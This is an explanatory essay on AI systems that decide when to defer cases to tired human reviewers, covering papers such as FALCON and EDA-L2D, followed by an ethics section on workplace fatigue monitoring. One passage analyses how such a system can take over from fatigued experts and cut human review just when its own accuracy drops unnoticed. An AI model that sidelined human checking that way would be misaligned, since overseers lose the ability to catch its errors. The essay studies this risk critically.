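The queue models assume that a person must eventually do every task. An AI system that can decide cases itself can also choose not to ask a person. Most such systems choose by comparing the person's accuracy with their own, as if the person never tired. Two papers from 2026 add fatigue to the comparison. Both report better results, but nearly all of their reviewers are simulated, and the gains depend heavily on how the simulated reviewers tire.

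### The ordinary rule

In learning to defer, the system hands a case to the person when the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the rule as

defer if P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

Here x is the case, y is the correct answer and m is the person's answer. The left side is the chance that the person is right about this case, and the right side is the chance that the AI's best guess is right. If the AI is 70 percent sure that a mole is benign, and a dermatologist is right about 80 percent of such moles, the dermatologist gets the case.

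The system has to estimate both probabilities from past cases that include the person's answers. A common method gives a classifier an extra output, "defer", alongside its labels, and all the outputs add up to one. Training rewards the system for putting weight on the correct label, and also on "defer" when the person got the case right. Mou and colleagues show that the best outputs are proportional to the probabilities in the rule. For the mole, the system would give 0.39 to "benign" (0.70 / 1.80), 0.17 to "malignant" and 0.44 to "defer". Because "defer" has the largest output, the system defers.

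This rule puts no cost on the person's time, and it has no memory of earlier cases.

### A price per question

The simplest correction is a fixed price. The system asks only if the person's accuracy exceeds its own by at least some amount c.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use a price like this to train a simulated robot arm, which learns to pick up a cube. The robot can ask an "oracle", which stands in for a human supervisor, what to do next. Its reward at each step is

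r + λf − cq

where r is the reward from the task itself, f is the oracle's correction, λ is the weight on that correction, and q is 1 if the robot asks and 0 if it doesn't. In their method, called SPARQ, the robot asks only when its progress has stalled or reversed. It also has a total budget of questions, and after each question it has to wait a set number of steps before it can ask again.

With SPARQ, the robot succeeded every time, compared with 61 percent of the time without help. It used about half as many questions as a robot that asked at every step. But a robot that asked at random moments also succeeded every time, with slightly fewer questions. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the task being simple.

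The penalty for asking was too small to have a practical effect. At 0.05 per question, SPARQ's penalty was about 0.03 lower per successful attempt than with constant asking, while total returns were close to 200. The robot that always asked even had the highest return after penalties (198.4, against 192.4 for SPARQ). Anyone who sets such a penalty by hand has to express it in the same units as the benefit.

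The compulsory wait comes closest to accounting for fatigue, because it spreads the questions out. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest that steady questioning avoids bursts that could fatigue people, though they did not measure fatigue. The wait also stays the same however many questions the supervisor has already answered.

Timing can also affect answers for reasons other than tiredness. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), people in virtual reality rated the behaviour of a robot moving near them. Feedback they volunteered was a better reflection of how safe they felt than feedback the system requested. A fixed penalty for asking doesn't account for this either.

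### What an early question costs later

Suppose an expert is right 95 percent of the time when fresh and 80 percent of the time after one review. Two cases arrive, and the AI has an 85 percent chance of being right about the first and a 60 percent chance of being right about the second.

| Cases the expert decides | Case one | Case two | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.45 |
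| Case one only | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| Case two only | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.80 |

The ordinary rule sends both cases to the expert, even if the system has an exact measure of the expert's fatigue. This is because a fresh expert outperforms the AI on case one, and a tired expert still outperforms it on case two. But the system does better overall if it saves the expert for case two, because reviewing case one gains 0.10 on that case and tires the expert enough to lose 0.15 on case two.

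A cap on the number of reviews can make things worse, because it limits how many questions the system asks without helping it choose which ones to ask. If the expert may do only one review and the system follows the ordinary rule, it uses that review on case one and ends up with 1.55.

A fixed penalty for each question would work here if it were between 0.10 and 0.35. But if the second case were one the AI gets right 97 percent of the time, it wouldn't need the expert, and asking about the first case would gain 0.10 without any later loss. A system with a penalty above 0.10 would not ask. Since the original pair of cases needs a penalty above 0.10, no single penalty is right for both pairs.

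The correct price depends on what is still to come. Let F(n) be the number of correct answers the system can expect from the remaining cases if the expert has already done n reviews. The system should ask when

expert's accuracy now − AI's accuracy ≥ F(n) − F(n + 1)

In the first pair, F(0) is 0.95 and F(1) is 0.80 after case one, so the first review reduces F by 0.15. The system will rarely know what the next case is, but it can use averages. If the next case is the hard one with probability q and the easy one otherwise, the expected reduction is 0.15q, and saving the expert is better only if q is above two-thirds. On the last case of a shift, the reduction is zero.

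This reasoning assumes that reviewing itself lowers the expert's accuracy. If the expert's accuracy would fall to 80 percent by case two anyway, because of the time of day or poor sleep, not asking on case one wouldn't make the expert more accurate on case two. Asking only on case two would then give 0.85 + 0.80, or 1.65, while asking on both would give 1.75. A designer needs to know whether reviewers tire from reviewing or from the passing of time, and records of working shifts mostly can't separate the two.

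If case two can wait until a break has restored the expert to 95 percent, asking twice gives 1.90. The table also omits this option, which may be the best.

### How FALCON learns the price

Zhang and colleagues built FALCON, a system that learns by trial and error how heavily to weigh cumulative workload when deciding whether to ask a person. It works through a session of 100 or 200 images, choosing whether the AI or a simulated expert will decide each one.

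The system keeps a counter, ρ, of the expert's cumulative workload. The counter starts at zero, rises by one whenever the expert reviews an image, and stays where it is when the AI decides. The expert's accuracy, w, depends on the counter. During a warm-up it is

w = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ / aL)²

and afterwards

w = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − bL)))

L is the number of images in the session. Accuracy starts at w₀, reaches w_peak after aL reviews, and then falls towards w_base. It has fallen halfway after bL reviews, and k sets how sharply it falls. With one of Zhang and colleagues' illustrative settings (a = 0.05, b = 0.375 and k = 0.1), an expert in a session of 100 images would perform as follows.

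| Reviews done | 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 96% | 83% | 73% | 70% |

The system takes the current image and the counter as input, and a memory layer carries information forward from earlier in the session. It earns one point for every correct final answer, whether from the AI or the expert. As it trains, it also learns to estimate how many points are still to come from any situation, which is the role of F above. A question that helps with the current image but worsens the expert's performance on later ones lowers that estimate, so the system can learn not to ask it without anyone having to set a penalty for reviews.

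There is a second price, which has nothing to do with tiredness. Zhang and colleagues want to control coverage, the share of images the AI decides alone. For coverage of about 40 percent, they require the expert's share to stay between 55 and 65 percent. In mathematical terms this makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process, in which each choice changes the next situation and the choices together have to respect a limit. Training then maximises

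J_r − λ_u × max(0, J_c − 0.65) − λ_l × max(0, 0.55 − J_c)

where J_r is the expected reward and J_c is the share of images that go to the expert. The multiplier λ_u grows for as long as the expert's share is above 65 percent, which makes each further review less attractive. The other multiplier, λ_l, grows while the share is below 55 percent and pushes the system to ask more. One works as a price on review and the other as a subsidy.

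The multipliers adjust during training but don't rise as an expert gets tired during a session. Only the learned estimate of future points accounts for this fatigue. FALCON therefore combines a uniform penalty, used to meet a quota, with a penalty that varies with workload.

Each training session uses a new simulated expert with a randomly drawn curve. On Cifar100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, experts start at 70 to 90 percent accuracy and fall towards 40 to 50 percent. The trained system can then work with experts who were not part of its training.

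### How much better it does

Zhang and colleagues compare systems by plotting accuracy against coverage, from 0 to 100 percent, and taking the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy across all levels of coverage. The table compares FALCON with the best of four earlier deferral methods on each test. In the last three rows, every system trained on the kind of expert it would face.

| Test | FALCON | Best rival | Gain |
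|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar100 | 74.01 | 71.01 | 3.00 |
| MiceBone (microscope images of bone) | 86.08 | 84.61 | 1.47 |
| Flickr10K (photographs sorted by emotion) | 64.40 | 63.26 | 1.14 |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 84.13 | 83.24 | 0.89 |
| Cifar100, expert hardly tires | 79.58 | 78.78 | 0.80 |
| Cifar100, normal fatigue | 76.93 | 73.10 | 3.83 |
| Cifar100, rapid fatigue | 72.36 | 67.36 | 5.00 |

When the expert tired quickly, their accuracy fell from above 90 percent to below 50 percent in the first 80 steps, and sharing the work between the AI and the expert gave better results than leaving it all to either one. When the expert hardly tired and stayed above 80 percent, sharing brought no such benefit, which is unsurprising because the AI alone was right only 65 percent of the time.

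Which row applies in practice depends on how reviewers behave. In the English screening records, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in sensitivity over 200 cases. An employer whose reviewers behave similarly should expect a figure closer to 0.80 than to 5.00.

Better timing is also unlikely to explain the gains, because the simulation leaves very little room for it. Suppose two systems each send 40 out of 100 images to the same expert. The expert's accuracy depends only on the number of reviews done so far, not on which image is shown, so both systems get the same expected number of correct answers from the expert. Any difference between them must come from the 60 images that the AI keeps. The best plan is therefore to send the 40 images the AI is least sure about. An ordinary system with a fixed cut-off for the AI's confidence could do almost exactly that without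 counting workload.

The reason FALCON's lead grows with fatigue is then unclear. Zhang and colleagues credit the planning, since an ordinary method did worse than FALCON even with the same memory layer. But the methods also differ in other ways. Some of the other methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, which can change how accurate the AI is on the images it keeps. The other methods also needed the expert's answer to every training image. An expert who answers everything will be more tired than one who answers 40 percent, so these methods may have been trained with a less accurate expert than the one they were tested with. A simple rule that hands over the images with the lowest AI confidence would have been a useful comparison, but it isn't among the four methods compared with FALCON.

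Planning should matter more under conditions that the simulation leaves out, the most important of which is recovery within a session. Zhang and colleagues let the expert recover only between sessions, so a pause halfway through has no effect on the counter. If breaks restored accuracy, as they do in the queue models, a system that planned ahead could space out the reviews and get more correct answers from the same number of them.

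Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they count every case as equally tiring. That assumption is especially likely to fail in a deferral system, which picks out the hard cases. Radiologists in the German screening study spent much less time on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal than on the rest, a difference that is lost when every case counts the same. The simulated expert is also as accurate on images that are difficult for the AI as on any others. Real experts often find the same images difficult, so handing them over is less useful than it appears in the simulation.

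### What fell from 78 to 66 percent

Zhang and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' "recall" fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. They report that FALCON still outperformed the other methods when the simulated expert's performance declined along the same curve. In machine learning, "recall" means sensitivity, not the recall rate used in breast screening, where a fall can be an improvement.

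The source is Cowley and Gale's *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (1997), which used results from a national self-assessment scheme in which British radiologists read a test set of mammograms. Scott and Gale's *How much is enough?* describes one such scheme, PERFORMS, which scores each reader on "Correct Recall", defined as a measure of sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues label their curve the "correct recall rate", so the figures almost certainly refer to sensitivity. A recall rate of 78 percent would also be very high for a test in which only about a third of the cases were cancers.

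Zhang and colleagues therefore understood the term correctly, but sensitivity can fall without accuracy falling. According to the 2014 review by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, readers in Cowley and Gale's study tended to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms as they went through 120 cases. In *The time course of cancer detection performance*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the readers' decision threshold was rising. If 40 of the 120 cases were cancers, a 12-point fall in sensitivity would mean about five fewer correct answers, and a six-point fall in false alarms among the other 80 cases would offset that loss. In FALCON's simulation, however, the expert gets more answers wrong overall.

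The timing is also less clear than the curve suggests. Cowley and Gale report in their abstract that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes, without giving percentages. Zhang and colleagues present the test of FALCON under the heading of human studies, but they used a simulated expert rather than a radiologist. Its performance followed the curve as it sorted images of colon tissue.

The screening recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, also falls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the recall rate of seven readers at one British centre was 2.3 percentage points higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. A designer who confused this rate with recall in the machine-learning sense, the share of actual cancers detected, could mistake the fall for a loss of ability.

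The confusion matters because these systems rate an expert by the share of answers that are right. A reviewer might at first catch 80 percent of errors and wrongly flag 10 percent of sound drafts, then later catch 60 percent and wrongly flag 3 percent. Over 1,000 drafts, ten of which contain an error, accuracy would rise from 90 to 97 percent while missed errors doubled from two to four. A system that counts correct answers would rate the reviewer as having improved with work and send more cases. The designer could avoid this by giving missed errors more weight than false alarms, but someone would have to decide how much more.

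### Learning when a particular person gets worse

EDA-L2D, a system by Mou and colleagues, keeps the ordinary rule but replaces the expert's fixed accuracy with an estimate for the current point in the session. In their simulations, accuracy depends only on that point, so extra questions do not tire the expert. EDA-L2D therefore responds to tiredness but does not treat its own requests as a cause of it. It would ask about both cases in the example above.

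An adjustment like this helps only if the expert is better than the AI at some times and worse at others, because otherwise knowing the time doesn't change who should decide.

One version has a separate "defer" output for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, and also takes as input whether the expert's last answer was right. That result is available only for cases the system handed over, so it keeps the last known result until the next one.

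In their first test, Mou and colleagues used simple images of animals and vehicles, and modelled their simulated experts on real crowd workers. The workers came from an existing dataset in which 2,571 people had each labelled 200 images, with an average accuracy of 94.9 percent. Only 18 of them got worse by more than 10 percentage points between the first hundred images and the second, and Mou and colleagues chose three of these. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, and failed four out of ten attention checks. Another dropped to about 15 percent accuracy around images 100 to 120 before recovering. The third declined in the second half and partly recovered.

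The table gives the accuracy of the AI and expert together, in percent, for the recurrent version. The last column shows the gain over the ordinary rule, with 95 percent intervals, when Mou and colleagues replayed the workers' real answers.

| Worker's pattern | Ordinary rule | EDA-L2D | EDA-L2D without the expert's record | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp late decline | 90.4 | 93.7 | 93.3 | +3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) |
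| Temporary lapse | 91.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 | +1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) |
| Gradual decline | 93.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 | +0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

The simulated gains range from 0.9 to 3.3 points, but the expert's recent record accounts for at most 0.36 of a point. The version with a separate output for each position, which does not use the record, does about as well. The system mostly learned when in a session each worker gets worse.

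The system could learn this because the simulated workers follow the same curve every time. The second worker's real lapse happened in only one session, perhaps because of an interruption such as a phone call. The simulation repeats it at the same point in every session, so the system learns to stop asking just before it. Real lapses don't recur at predictable times, although a slump after lunch might.

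In the replay of real answers, Mou and colleagues estimated each worker's curve from the same 200 answers that they replayed. The test images were new to the system, but the curve already showed roughly when that worker's mistakes would come. This weakens the replay as evidence. It would otherwise seem stronger than the simulation, because real people find some images harder than others and the simulated experts do not. A better test would estimate the curve from some of a person's sessions and use it on others.

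The recent record becomes more useful when the expert departs from the usual pattern. In one set of tests, the expert's accuracy dropped by an extra 15 points for five images. The record's contribution during the drop rose to 0.58 of a point for the first worker, but the system's total lead over the ordinary rule shrank for all three workers and nearly disappeared for the third. In another test, sessions ran ten images longer than in training. When the third worker was also ten points less accurate than expected, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary rule.

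Late feedback reduces the record's contribution further. When the system received results only every ten images, the contribution for the first worker fell from 0.36 to 0.15. Many real reviewers wait longer for feedback. In breast screening, a missed cancer may take up to three years to be discovered.

### A radiologist who swings from guessing to perfection

In the second test of EDA-L2D, Mou and colleagues used chest x-rays and measured the results by AUROC, the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random x-ray that shows a condition than to a random one that doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average over 14 conditions rose from 0.792 with the ordinary rule to 0.836 with the recurrent version. With a simulated emergency radiologist, it rose from 0.774 to 0.806.

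These gains are respectable, but the simulated radiologists behind them are extreme. Their daily pattern comes from the study of residents' draft reports at University Hospital Basel. That study measured changes in wording, not accuracy, so Mou and colleagues rescaled the pattern using accuracy figures from another source. It runs from 69.5 percent, a radiologist's accuracy on lung consolidation, to 88.5 percent, the accuracy on fluid around the lungs. The simulation therefore assumes that fatigue lowers accuracy by as much as moving from an easy diagnosis to a hard one.

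Even that 19-point swing was too small to change who should decide at any time in the week. Mou and colleagues therefore multiplied the variation within each day by six (by three for the emergency radiologist) and the differences between days by two. The general radiologist's performance then ranges from 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, to 100 percent. They describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of real performance. The result before amplification is probably more useful to a hospital, because it suggests that a realistic amount of drift would not change the ordinary rule's decisions.

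The third test, on abusive tweets, is even more artificial. In one setup, the expert's accuracy falls from 100 to 55 percent over ten tweets, and the recurrent version gains 1.35 points.

Mou and colleagues support their claim that radiologists drift with a study of 197 of them, in which specificity fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020), which reports the study, also found that specificity was higher again in the early afternoon and that time of day had no significant effect on sensitivity. Accumulated workload does not explain the afternoon recovery well, unless a lunch break caused it. A system that learned only that radiologists are less accurate in the late morning might take suspicious cases away from people whose ability to find cancers had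 not measurably changed.

### When the system stops asking

Suppose an expert makes several mistakes before lunch and EDA-L2D stops sending them cases. After lunch the expert is fresh, but the last recorded answer is still wrong, and no new answers arrive to update the record. If the system has learned that people usually improve after lunch, it will start sending cases again, but it can't detect whether this expert's recovery differs from the usual pattern. FALCON has a cruder form of this problem because its counter never falls during a session and it doesn't track whether the expert's answers are right.

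A system that asks an expert only occasionally can't estimate the expert's current accuracy precisely. If it sends five of the next 100 cases, an expert who has recovered to 90 percent accuracy will get at least four right 92 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for an expert still at 70 percent. Getting four out of five right is therefore weak evidence that the expert has recovered.

Mou and colleagues suggest that a system could defer occasionally just to gather feedback. This means sending real cases to someone the system has estimated to be unreliable, which is hard to defend if the cases involve patients. Planted test cases avoid that risk, but they add to the workload the system is supposed to reduce.

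A more serious danger is that the AI misjudges its own accuracy when it takes over. Suppose that late in a shift the expert is right 75 percent of the time and the AI estimates its own accuracy at 85 percent, so it decides the next 100 cases alone. If the estimate is correct, the AI gets ten more right than the expert would have. If a new scanner has cut its accuracy to 60 percent, it gets 15 fewer right, and nobody is checking the cases to notice. Early in the shift, the same fault would have produced a run of disagreements with a fresh expert.

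The two failures can easily happen together. A major accident at night, for example, can present tired staff with injuries that were rare in the AI's training data. Neither paper tests this, because in their simulations only the expert changes during a session and the mix of cases stays the same.

In their impact statement, Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system which takes over from a tired expert can reduce human oversight just when the model errs. They say experts should be able to override the system, but experts can override only the decisions they see. FALCON's lower limit on review guarantees some human involvement, though only on average, and the system still picks the cases. Having a rested person check a random sample of the decisions the AI makes alone would be a better safeguard, because the AI's confidence would not affect which cases the person sees.

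The same statement describes a risk to the experts. To estimate when an expert's performance is getting worse, the system has to keep a record of their mistakes over time, which an employer could use to monitor them. Mou and colleagues say the record should be used only for the deferral decision.

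## Ethical risks of managing people by fatigue and workload signals

Mou and colleagues would allow employers to use a record of each reviewer's mistakes only for deferral, but an employer who holds such a record can easily find other uses for it.

Fatigue-aware deferral systems have so far been tested mostly on simulated experts, so there is little direct evidence of how they affect workers. The closest evidence comes from warehouses, trucking, offices and content moderation, where employers already use monitoring data to manage people.

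### Why employers measure fatigue

In 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. US investigators concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, although they could not tell how much it contributed to the crash. Airlines limit pilots' duty hours to prevent such accidents, and many ask pilots to report when they are too tired to fly and promise not to punish them for it.

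Fatigue also hurts workers themselves. An interim report on Amazon's warehouses by the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions cites a 2005 study in which jobs with overtime had a 61 percent higher injury rate than jobs without it. An employer who avoids addressing fatigue out of respect for workers' privacy may be leaving them to work until they get hurt.

Much of the protection against fatigue in aviation comes from limits on hours, which apply to every pilot and don't require anyone to work out how tired a particular pilot is. Most of the ethical risks arise when an employer infers one person's state and acts on it.

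### Using routing data to judge people

An employer that collects data to route work can later use it as evidence for discipline or dismissal. Reuse is easy because each record already includes a name and a time, and the data costs almost nothing to keep.

Employees at Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record the items they store, pick and pack. Amazon used this data to manage stock in real time and to see who needed help or should move to another task. It also used the data to assess employees every week, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that Amazon monitored 43 quality indicators through the scanners. Supervisors could see an employee's latest error, the time of each scan and any interruptions.

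One Amazon indicator showed when a scanner had been idle for ten minutes or more. According to SecurityWeek, Amazon said it used this to find problems in the supply chain, while CNIL objected that employees might have to justify every pause. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a scanner may be idle because a delivery is stuck or because a worker has paused.

CNIL fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023. Two years later, France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land, the court accepted three indicators that CNIL had considered unlawful, including the one for idle time, but agreed that Amazon had not justified keeping all its indicators for 31 days. The distinction between collecting a signal and keeping it is useful for fatigue monitoring too. A supervisor can respond to today's slowdown by offering a break, but a month of recorded slowdowns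 is mainly useful for judging the person. CNIL thought weekly totals would be enough even for appraisal and training.

Deferral systems differ in how much of a worker's history they need. FALCON's counter starts at zero each session, so an employer could delete the count at the end of the shift. EDA-L2D has to learn from a person's past mistakes, so the employer holds a much more sensitive record.

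### Accurate but exhausted

A system that assigns cases by accuracy alone gives no relief to a reviewer who is suffering but still accurate. Suppose two reviewers start a shift at 92 percent accuracy. After four hours, one has dropped to 80 percent. The other still scores 92, but only by concentrating so hard that she goes home with a headache every evening. The system sends fewer cases to the first reviewer and, if they share a queue, more to the second. People often work harder to keep their results up, so accuracy may be one of the last things to change.

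The same logic treats any recovery from fatigue as spare capacity. Savla and Frazzoli's threshold policy, for example, would keep a reviewer with a backlog at the fatigue threshold all day.

Something similar has happened to US truck drivers. They may drive for at most 11 hours before a long rest, and since late 2017 most have had to use a device that logs their driving time automatically. The sociologist Karen Levy, who spent years interviewing truckers for her book *Data Driven* (2022), found that companies combine these logs with their own tracking, so a dispatcher can see that a driver who has pulled over still has legal hours left. Levy quotes messages in which a dispatcher kept telling a driver who was trying to sleep to get moving because he had hours available. The company had come to treat a limit meant to protect drivers as the amount of driving it expected from them.

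Content moderators, who review posts for harmful material, have not had much more time to recover. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported in The Verge that contractors moderating Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona, got nine minutes of "wellness time" a day for when the material became too much. Auditors checked a sample of their decisions against an accuracy target of 95 percent. That score would not have shown whether a moderator who met the target was lying awake at night.

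The most detailed dispute about intensification concerns Amazon's US warehouses. An internal study called Project Elderwand estimated that people who pick items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or one every 18 or 19 seconds, before their risk of lower-back injury rose, according to Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff, finds that workers regularly exceeded the limit, and that Amazon refused to impose it and kept using very short breaks that had not reduced such injuries.

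Another internal study, Project Soteria, found that injury risk fell when workers had more time off and managers paused discipline for slowness. According to the Senate report covered in ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, company leaders turned down a request to make the changes permanent and asked the team how to raise productivity without making injuries worse. An employer could similarly use a fatigue monitor to find out how much faster people can work before their fatigue scores rise.

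Amazon disputes this account. It told ABC News that a second team had checked Soteria's methods and found the results invalid, and it calls the investigation an attempt to support a false narrative. The Senate staff relied heavily on nearly 500 workers who came forward, and people with bad experiences are more likely to do that. But Amazon supplied only 285 documents in 18 months, which made it hard to check the workers' accounts against its records.

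### What monitoring does to stress and performance

Monitoring doesn't seem to produce the better work for which some employers would accept unhappy workers. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. It also found that monitoring raises stress whatever form it takes, though workers had better attitudes when it was more transparent and less invasive.

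An earlier draft of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), uses 73 samples and breaks down the results by the employer's stated purpose for monitoring. The table gives the correlation between monitoring and each outcome, adjusted for measurement error, with 95 percent confidence intervals. A correlation of zero means no relationship.

| Purpose of monitoring | Performance | Stress |
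|---|---|---|
| All purposes | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Appraisal, loss prevention or profit | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) |
| Administration and safety | 0.16 (0.01 to 0.30) | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) |
| No stated purpose | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.05) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) |

Fatigue monitoring fits best in the third row, which has the best result for performance. Its stress figure comes from only four samples with 538 people, and the interval includes zero. The claim that monitoring is stressful whatever its purpose is therefore less secure for safety monitoring than for the rest. The draft found no studies that measured stress when the purpose was to help workers develop. The published version had more samples, so it may have firmer figures for these groups.

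*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) analysed 70 samples and reached similar conclusions. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction. A correlation of 0.11 is small. If half of a large workforce were monitored, a random monitored worker would be more stressed than a random unmonitored one about 56 times in 100. Performance targets and feedback may make the effects on stress and satisfaction worse. Siegel and colleagues also suspect, plausibly, that laboratory studies, such as one in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, understate the effects of monitoring.

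More recent evidence links monitoring to fatigue itself. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2022 telephone survey of 27,242 workers in 29 European countries. Workers whose employers used digital devices to monitor them had 12 percent higher odds of reporting fatigue that their work had caused or worsened (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 19 percent). In a group where 38 percent report such fatigue, that would raise the share to about 41 percent. This estimate is adjusted for time pressure and lack of autonomy. Monitoring may do much of its harm by creating those conditions, so the full effect could be larger. But each worker was surveyed only once, so the link may instead exist because employers monitor tiring jobs more.

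A fatigue monitor could therefore slightly increase the fatigue it is meant to measure. I think this is a minor objection to a monitor that prevents crashes, but a serious one to a monitor used only to improve routing slightly.

### Working to the measure

People who lose pay or interesting work when they seem tired will try not to seem tired. A reviewer could report feeling alert, click at an even pace, or leave each case open for an extra half-minute to look thorough. None of this would help them catch more errors. Someone who wanted lighter work could fake signs of fatigue.

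In 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees after an inquiry into simulated keyboard activity, which makes an idle computer look busy. Siegel and colleagues found a small positive correlation (0.09) between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, such as working less than agreed or wasting the employer's resources. Workers may be retaliating against a sign of distrust, but employers may also be quicker to monitor workplaces where people misbehave.

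A measure can improve without a clear fall in risk, as happened in US trucking. Drivers used to falsify paper logs of their hours, which electronic logging devices made much harder. Scott, Balthrop and Miller studied inspection and crash records and found that drivers then kept to the limits on hours more often, but crashes did not clearly fall. Drivers at small companies also committed more unsafe driving offences, such as speeding. Many truckers earn by the mile, so they still had a reason to hurry. A 600-mile trip takes ten hours at 60 miles an hour and just over eight and a half at 70, so a driver who loses 85 minutes at a loading dock can make up the time by speeding.

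Monitoring works better when the employer measures what it wants to change. Siegel and colleagues cite a study in which airline captains burned less fuel when given a target for it. Fatigue is harder to manage this way because blinks, pauses and ratings are only signs of it, and a worker can change them without resting.

### Who gets misread

Suppose a drowsiness camera wrongly flags alert reviewers on 5 percent of shifts, or 30 percent if they have drooping eyelids. If each flag ends a shift an hour early without pay, then over 200 shifts a reviewer with drooping eyelids would lose about 60 hours' pay to false flags, while other reviewers would lose about 10. If a fifth of the staff had drooping eyelids, the average rate of false flags would be 10 percent, and the camera's maker could truthfully advertise that it clears alert people 90 percent of the time.

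This kind of error has already affected drivers. In 2022 a Chinese motoring blogger with narrow eyes complained that his XPeng car kept classifying him as asleep and docked points from his driver-assistance score.

Other signals have similar weaknesses. Heart-rate variability declines with age and with some antidepressants, so a monitor that treats low variability as a sign of strain may wrongly flag older reviewers or those taking these drugs. A dyslexic reviewer may take longer over each case without being tired. A model that assumes an ordinary body clock may lead to reduced hours for a permanent night worker who has adapted to the schedule, yet fail to detect fatigue in a colleague who slept badly before a day shift.

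Calibrating the system to each person might reduce some of these errors, but it requires more data about that person. A reviewer may also have to disclose a disability or a prescription to explain an odd reading and get their normal hours back.

### When authority passes to the AI

If an AI system takes over whenever it judges a person to be tired, it will take over most often at night, at the end of long shifts and in departments with too few staff. Patients scanned at 4 am would then be less likely to have a person look at their scans than patients scanned at 10 am. The hospital would also have less reason to hire another night radiologist, because the system would appear to have solved the problem.

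A reviewer is in a weak position to object to being judged too fatigued to work. A system can show that they have handled 150 cases and made two recent mistakes, but they have no comparable way to prove that they can still judge the next case. The two mistakes may also mean only that the cases were hard.

Some cars respond more cautiously when the driver stops responding, taking control only to slow down and stop. The equivalent in case review would be to hold the case for a rested colleague and let the AI decide alone only when waiting would be more dangerous.

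### Who answers for the error

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to address the complacency that automation encourages.

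The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame when a system they barely control fails. The Uber case is a less clear example than many review jobs would be, because the operator was using a phone. If a reviewer has 90 seconds for a draft that needs two minutes, even a conscientious one will miss things, and the log will show the reviewer's name beside each approval.

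An employer can use a fatigue score against a reviewer. If the score was high, the employer can ask why the reviewer kept working, and if it was low, the reviewer can no longer use fatigue as an excuse. A high score also shows that the employer could have known the reviewer was tired, which gives the reviewer some protection as long as the record exists. Deleting fatigue data therefore reduces the risk of reuse but may destroy evidence that the pace was unreasonable. An employer could avoid most of this conflict by deleting the personal signals and keeping records of the queue, such as how many cases arrived each hour and how many people were on duty.

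### Safeguards and the risks they remove

The table compares six safeguards. The entries are judgements from the mechanisms above rather than measured effects.

| Safeguard | Reuse | Intensification | Gaming | Unequal error | Lost oversight | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the queue | Removes | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Helps if extra cases wait | Reduces |
| Self-chosen breaks | Removes | Reduces | Removes | Removes | Little effect | Little effect |
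| Data held by the worker | Mostly removes | Little effect | Reduces | Reduces | Little effect | Depends on who can see it |
| Separation from appraisal | Reduces | Little effect | Reduces | Reduces lost pay | Little effect | Reduces |
| Right to override | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces | Reduces | Could increase |
| Workers' say in design | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |

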